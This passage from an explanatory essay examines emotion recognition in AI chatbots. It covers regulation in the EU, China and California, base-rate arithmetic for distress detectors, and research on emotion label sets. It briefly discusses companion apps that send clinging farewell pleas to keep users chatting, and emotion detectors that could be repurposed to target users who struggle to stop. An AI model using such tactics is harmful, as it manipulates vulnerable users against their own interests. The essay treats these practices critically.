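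These differences partly reflect different ideas of what a feeling towards a machine is. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Embedding Values and Procedural Defence"), compared the Chinese draft with the laws of California and New York. According to 辛, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let people decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and considers how an artificial relationship affects their place among other people. If an adult spent every evening with an AI companion and was content, the American approach would treat this as a personal choice, while the Chinese approach would treat it as a warning sign.

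Some American writers prefer the broader approach. Just Security argues that the United States should stop relying on scattered state laws about children and suicide, and treat emotional dependence as a risk at any age. That would give regulators broader grounds to act, but they would have to define dependence, and cultural disagreements over ideal affect and family obligations would then become legal disagreements.

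| Rule | Does it cover typed chat? | Effect on emotion detection | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban at work and in education | No, on the Commission's reading | Forbids it, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| EU duty to inform | No | Allows it if people are told | 2 August 2026 |
| EU high-risk duties | No | Allows it under extra conditions | 2 December 2027 |
| China's measures | Yes | Require detection of distress | 15 July 2026 |
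| California's SB 243 | Yes | Requires recognition of crises in practice | 1 January 2026 |

### Detection as a hazard and as a duty

The EU and Chinese rules conflict less than they seem to. A company that offers a text-based companion in both places can look for distress in the user's words without falling under the EU's emotion recognition rules. The conflict arises with voice, because listening for distress in the user's tone would help to meet a duty in China but would count as emotion recognition in the EU. If a school there required students to use a spoken companion that did this, the company would have to rely on the exception for medical or safety reasons.

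The EU's scientific doubts also apply to typed chat, because both people and models misread emotions in writing. If cultural variation makes it risky to infer a student's feelings from a voice, it is also risky to infer them from the typed words "I cannot face my parents". Privacy is the better argument for treating the two differently. People choose their words but have much less control over a trembling voice, so voice software can reveal feelings they never decided to share. That justifies stricter rules for voices, but it doesn't make conclusions drawn from text any more accurate.

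China's approach has the opposite difficulty, because a duty to detect distress doesn't make detection reliable. Even an excellent detector raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. By OpenAI's estimate, about 1,500 in every million weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else:

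correct alarms: 0.90 × 1,500 = 1,350

false alarms: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

Only about one alarm in eight would be correct. That is accurate enough for a chatbot to gently ask whether the user is safe, since a false alarm then does little harm, but not to telephone a relative. For the student, a call home could bring about what they were afraid of, and a company whose list of emotions left out shame might never understand why.

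An emotion detector built to protect users can also be used to exploit them. The label a company uses to decide when to offer a crisis line also identifies people who may find it hard to stop using the chatbot. A law that requires detection therefore also needs to limit what companies may do with the results. China's measures do this in general terms by prohibiting the misuse of user information.

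### Would these laws stop a clinging goodbye?

Rules on emotion recognition would not have stopped the farewell lines, because the apps didn't need to recognise any emotion to send them. The AI Act's separate ban on manipulative techniques isn't limited to biometric data, but it applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Months of nightly pressure on a suicidal user might meet that threshold, but keeping someone chatting for an extra minute and a half is very unlikely to.

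Telling users that they are talking to AI, as California and the EU both require, would probably do little to prevent manipulation. The participants in the American experiments knew that Jessie was an AI companion, but many still stayed to answer politely.

China's December 2025 draft dealt with the problem most directly. According to the financial news service 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025), providers of emotional support had to offer a convenient way out and could not prevent users from leaving. If a user asked to leave with a button or a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. A company could comply without inferring anyone's feelings, since software that can detect a goodbye and respond with a plea to stay can end the chat instead.

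## Can emotion categories be chosen better?

A developer who finds a fixed label set too crude could have the software accept any feeling word, use scales instead of names, work from a separate list for each language, keep the raters' disagreements or ask the user. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, lists 50 points for developers to consider, starting with whether the system should infer what a person feels, what the person is trying to convey, or what a reader would think the person feels. Mohammad argues that no machine can determine someone's true emotional state, but that some can infer enough to be useful. For the student who failed the exam, an inference is useful if it leads to a better reply.

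### Words that people choose for themselves

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues built a test called EXPRESS from the words Reddit users apply to their own feelings. They compiled a list of 271 emotions from several theories and searched for posts whose writers used one to describe themselves, as in "I feel ashamed". They found 251 of the 271, in more than 33,000 posts averaging 259 words. The Reddit comments in Google's dataset average 13 words, so EXPRESS gives a model much more context.

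The researchers hid the feeling word and asked 14 language models to supply it. They scored whether each model gave the writer's exact word. They also compared the model's word with the writer's using a profile of ten yes-or-no marks, which show whether people associate a word with each of Plutchik's eight emotions and with positive or negative sentiment. "Angry" and "furious" have the same profile, so a model that swaps them still gets credit on this second measure. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

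| What GPT-4o received | Exact word | Same profile |
|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 31.3% | 38.8% |
| Four random examples as well | 35.0% | 42.2% |
| Four examples similar to the post | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| An instruction to think step by step | 31.0% | 38.3% |

RoBERTa, a far smaller model from 2019, found the exact word 31.8 per cent of the time, probably because it was trained to fill gaps in text. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

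However, GPT-4o's word can fit a post even when it differs from the writer's. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts in which the two words had different profiles and showed both words to three emotion experts without saying which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases and the writer's in 89, though they often disagreed with one another (a kappa of .21). With 251 words available, several often fit, so an exact match is too strict a test. But the experts could only judge which word sounded plausible, while the writers knew what they had felt.

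The models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "frustrated" and "ashamed", while people more often wrote "scared", "sad", "tired" and "embarrassed". So a model with an open vocabulary can call the student ashamed, but may do so too readily. A student who would have said "embarrassed" could find the stronger word hurtful.

A larger vocabulary also makes raters appear to agree less. Suppose ten people read the student's message, and four write "ashamed", three "embarrassed" and three "humiliated". Two of them picked at random would choose the same word only 27 per cent of the time, although all ten understood much the same thing. Given Ekman's six labels, all ten might tick "sadness" and agree perfectly on a worse answer. High agreement is therefore a poor reason to prefer a short list, although a company can't easily tell careless raters from thoughtful ones when agreement is low.

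One remedy is to borrow the writing task that Deas and colleagues gave their models, rather than rely on a single missing word. A developer could have a model write what an ashamed student might say, then ask students whether it sounds like them.

### Scales and appraisals

Rating emotions on scales avoids the choice between similar emotion words. The exam message is clearly unpleasant on the valence scale, but the student's arousal is unknown, since they could be pacing the room or lying in bed.

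Models have the same difficulty. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, had four models rate 2,000 English sentences that people had already rated. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at .49 to .67 for valence, but only .19 to .34 for arousal. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) also found that models predicted arousal poorly, though training on labelled examples helped a great deal. People find the scale confusing too. *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* describes a study whose participants took the middle of the arousal scale to mean no arousal at all.

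A person's appraisals, meaning their own judgements of an event, are a better guide than emotion categories to how a chatbot should reply. A student who doubts they can face their parents could use help planning the conversation, while one who complains of unfair marking should get different advice.

Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues (2025), in *Do Machines Think Emotionally?*, built the CoRE benchmark to examine which appraisals models connect with which emotions. GPT-4o wrote everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, including shame and guilt, and the researchers kept 308 of them. The researchers then asked seven models to name the emotion they would feel in each scenario and rate it on 16 scales, such as pleasantness, effort, certainty, unfairness and their own responsibility. CoRE therefore tests a model's ideas about emotions, not how well it would read a user's appraisals.

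The ratings mostly made psychological sense. In all seven models, unfairness predicted anger better than unpleasantness did, and feeling responsible strongly predicted guilt. But guilt, shame and sadness had similar ratings, so appraisals may not distinguish between the labels that could fit the student's message.

The models also differed in which appraisals best predicted each emotion. Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the appraisals for each emotion and compared the rankings between models, using a measure on which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged .28 for guilt, the highest of the 15 emotions, and .13 for shame. With only about 20 scenarios per emotion, chance could account for some of the disagreement. Still, a company that works out "shame" from appraisal scores should recheck its formula whenever it changes its model.

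Appraisals also take a lot of work to label, because a rater has to answer as many as 16 questions about each text. A two-sentence message may not contain the answers. The student, for example, doesn't say whether they blame themselves, the examiner or a week of flu.

### A separate list for each language

A team can also gather feeling words in each language instead of translating an English list. *MASIVE* searched Spanish posts for phrases such as "me siento triste y …" ("I feel sad and …") and used whatever adjective came next as a new search term. The first search terms were translations of Ekman's six emotions, so the method still started from an imported list, but the search soon went well beyond those six.

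The researchers also machine-translated posts and labels between English and Spanish, and found that models needed text written by native speakers, rather than translations, to do well. A company can't expect the full benefit of a local vocabulary if it fills its training set with text translated from English.

Separate lists make comparison difficult. If the Korean list has a word for disgrace in front of one's family and the English list has only "embarrassed", the company can't count which group of users feels more shame. It can still make a coarser comparison by having bilingual speakers assign each local word to a shared category. Persian *ænduh*, for instance, can go under "unpleasant" without anyone deciding whether it means grief or regret. Nobody can recover *ænduh* from "unpleasant", so it makes sense to store the local word and merge it with others only when a comparison requires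 it.

A local list also needs local raters, and in BRIGHTER, texts in many of the languages had only three each. Naming the user's country in a prompt takes much less work, but models asked to respond as someone of a given nationality often give stereotyped answers. Even a good local list may supply the right word for family disgrace, but it won't show whether this student's parents think in those terms.

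### Keeping every rater's answer

When a team reduces several ratings to one label, it usually loses the disagreement between raters. It can instead store the share of raters who chose each emotion. If two raters read the student's message as sad and a third as embarrassed, the record becomes 0.67 sadness and 0.33 embarrassment, and a classifier can learn to return both. Muhammad and colleagues released every individual answer in BRIGHTER, so other researchers can do this for all 28 languages. They can't recover shame this way, though, because BRIGHTER's raters couldn't select it.

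Inoshita and colleagues examined the individual ratings in Google's Reddit dataset and found that all the raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6 per cent of the comments. They then had each of four models label 2,000 comments 40 times, and compared the spread of each model's answers with the spread of the raters'. Their measure runs from 0, when the two spreads are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. The models scored between .45 and .59. An older, smaller model trained on the dataset scored .30.

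The four models were also bad at predicting which comments people would disagree about. Their uncertainty correlated with the raters' at .20 to .24, compared with .47 for the trained model, and statistical corrections narrowed the gap by at most 14 per cent. Repeatedly asking one model the same question is therefore a poor substitute for asking many people.

A small team of raters is likely to miss an uncommon reading. If one reader in ten would recognise shame in the student's message, a team of three has a 27 per cent chance of including such a reader (1 − 0.9³), and a team of 20 has an 88 per cent chance. The team would then have to decide whether the uncommon answer is an insight or a mistake. Mohammad raises the same problem and adds that some minority answers are malicious or racist.

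Even with a perfect record of disagreement, the chatbot has to write a single reply. When the record is split between sadness and shame, the student is the best person to say which fits.

### Asking the user

A chatbot that asks can offer its interpretation as a guess and then adopt the user's own words. It might ask the student, "Are you more worried about what your parents will do, or about what they'll think of you?" If the student answers that they have let everyone down, the chatbot can use that phrase from then on, without choosing between "shame" and "guilt".

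*When Good Design Becomes the Problem* argues for this approach under the name "affective sovereignty", people's right to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions. It proposes scoring systems on how much they override a user's interpretation and how often they remain misaligned after a correction. It demonstrates these scores in a proof of concept.

Some users would like such controls. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people designed features for their own support chatbots. One participant added a page for entering their current mood, and another added a button to set how sensitive the chatbot is to emotion in their messages. Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer (2026) built a chatbot with a second channel that shows the program's reasoning and emotional response alongside its replies. A display like that would let the student see that the chatbot had assumed sadness and object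 to it.

But a guess can change the answer it is meant to check. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), 64 people received feedback from a sensor that measures the skin's electrical activity. The system presented the readings as signs of being "alert and engaged", as signs of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. The description significantly affected how people judged their own feelings, and some set aside their own view because they believed the system had information they didn't. If a chatbot opens with "You sound ashamed", the student may accept the word. It is safer to ask an open question first and offer two or three possibilities only if the student gets stuck. People may trust a guess based on typed words less than one based on a sensor, but developers shouldn't assume so.

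Naming a feeling can also change it. *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018) cites laboratory studies in which people felt less distress at upsetting images after reporting their emotions. Its own study of Twitter users who wrote "I feel …" had consistent results. *Affect labeling* suggests that choosing between labels may help when distress is strong but increase distress when the feeling is mild. If so, a question about feelings might help the student on the night of the results but irritate someone complaining about a late bus.

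These studies test parts of the design separately. A trial of the whole design would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks about their feelings or one that acts on its own reading of them. It should measure how often users correct the chatbot, how many give up, and how users feel the next day.

Asking people what they feel takes time and effort, and some people can't answer. Mohammad points out that emotion research has mostly ignored people with alexithymia, who have trouble identifying and describing their feelings. In a crisis, such as if the student hinted at suicide, the chatbot should ask whether they are safe and point them to help before it tries to find out whether they are ashamed or afraid.

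### When a short shared list is enough

A short list of emotions is reasonable when a decision needs only coarse distinctions. A company that wants to know in which languages its replies upset users needs little more than "pleasant", "unpleasant" and "neutral", and it needs the same three in every language. Short lists also suit people who have to answer often, since hardly anyone would search through 251 words each time. *Understanding the Social Determinants of Mental Health of Undergraduate Students in Bangladesh* describes an app that asked students about their mood after every phone call for three weeks, with eight words to choose from: excited, cheerful, calm, neutral, bored, sad, tense and irritated.

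Models also score better with fewer labels. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) tested seven small open models on 36,308 of Google's Reddit comments. The smallest model did badly throughout. The others had average F1 scores of .21 to .29 with the full 28 labels, .33 to .37 with seven and .35 to .43 with four. When the researchers grouped the models' activations without using labels, the clearest division was into two groups that roughly matched pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

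However, much of the gain doesn't depend on asking the coarse question. Iyer and colleagues also merged the models' answers from the 28-label test into four groups. For five of the six larger models, the merged answers scored at least as well as the answers to a direct four-way question. A developer could therefore ask for the detailed label, store it for later checks, and use the coarse one when that is enough for the task. This would lose little accuracy, at least with small models and English text. The detailed labels need careful handling, because embarrassment and remorse were among the most strongly overlapping pairs in every model, and the student's message could easily fall between them.

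In the student's case, the label "unpleasant" is enough for a chatbot to avoid answering with a joke, but not to decide what to suggest about the parents.

### Questions for a developer to answer

Mohammad, who later worked on BRIGHTER, defends using names such as "joy" and "guilt" because people talk about their feelings in these terms. Developers can use these names without committing to basic emotion theory, provided they don't call them "basic emotions". In the ethics sheet, he also asks whether a system will describe individuals or large groups. Errors in thousands of messages may partly cancel out in a survey of public mood, but when a chatbot misreads the student, errors about other people don't offset the mistake.

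Other questions are who benefits from automating the task, who is missing from the data, and whether the people the system will judge helped to design it. Another is whether it works equally well for each group, which the developer can show by reporting their results separately. Mohammad warns that when software recognises only some ways of showing emotion, its users come to see those as the normal ones. A student who gets a warm reply to "I'm so ashamed" and a puzzled one to "I cannot face my parents" may learn to phrase feelings the first way.

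The sheet also says that people should be able to find out why a system made a prediction about them, and contest it. So when the student writes "that's not it" to a chatbot that has stored "sad" in its memory or passed the label to another system, the developer has to make sure that the correction reaches those places too, and that the student doesn't just get an apology.
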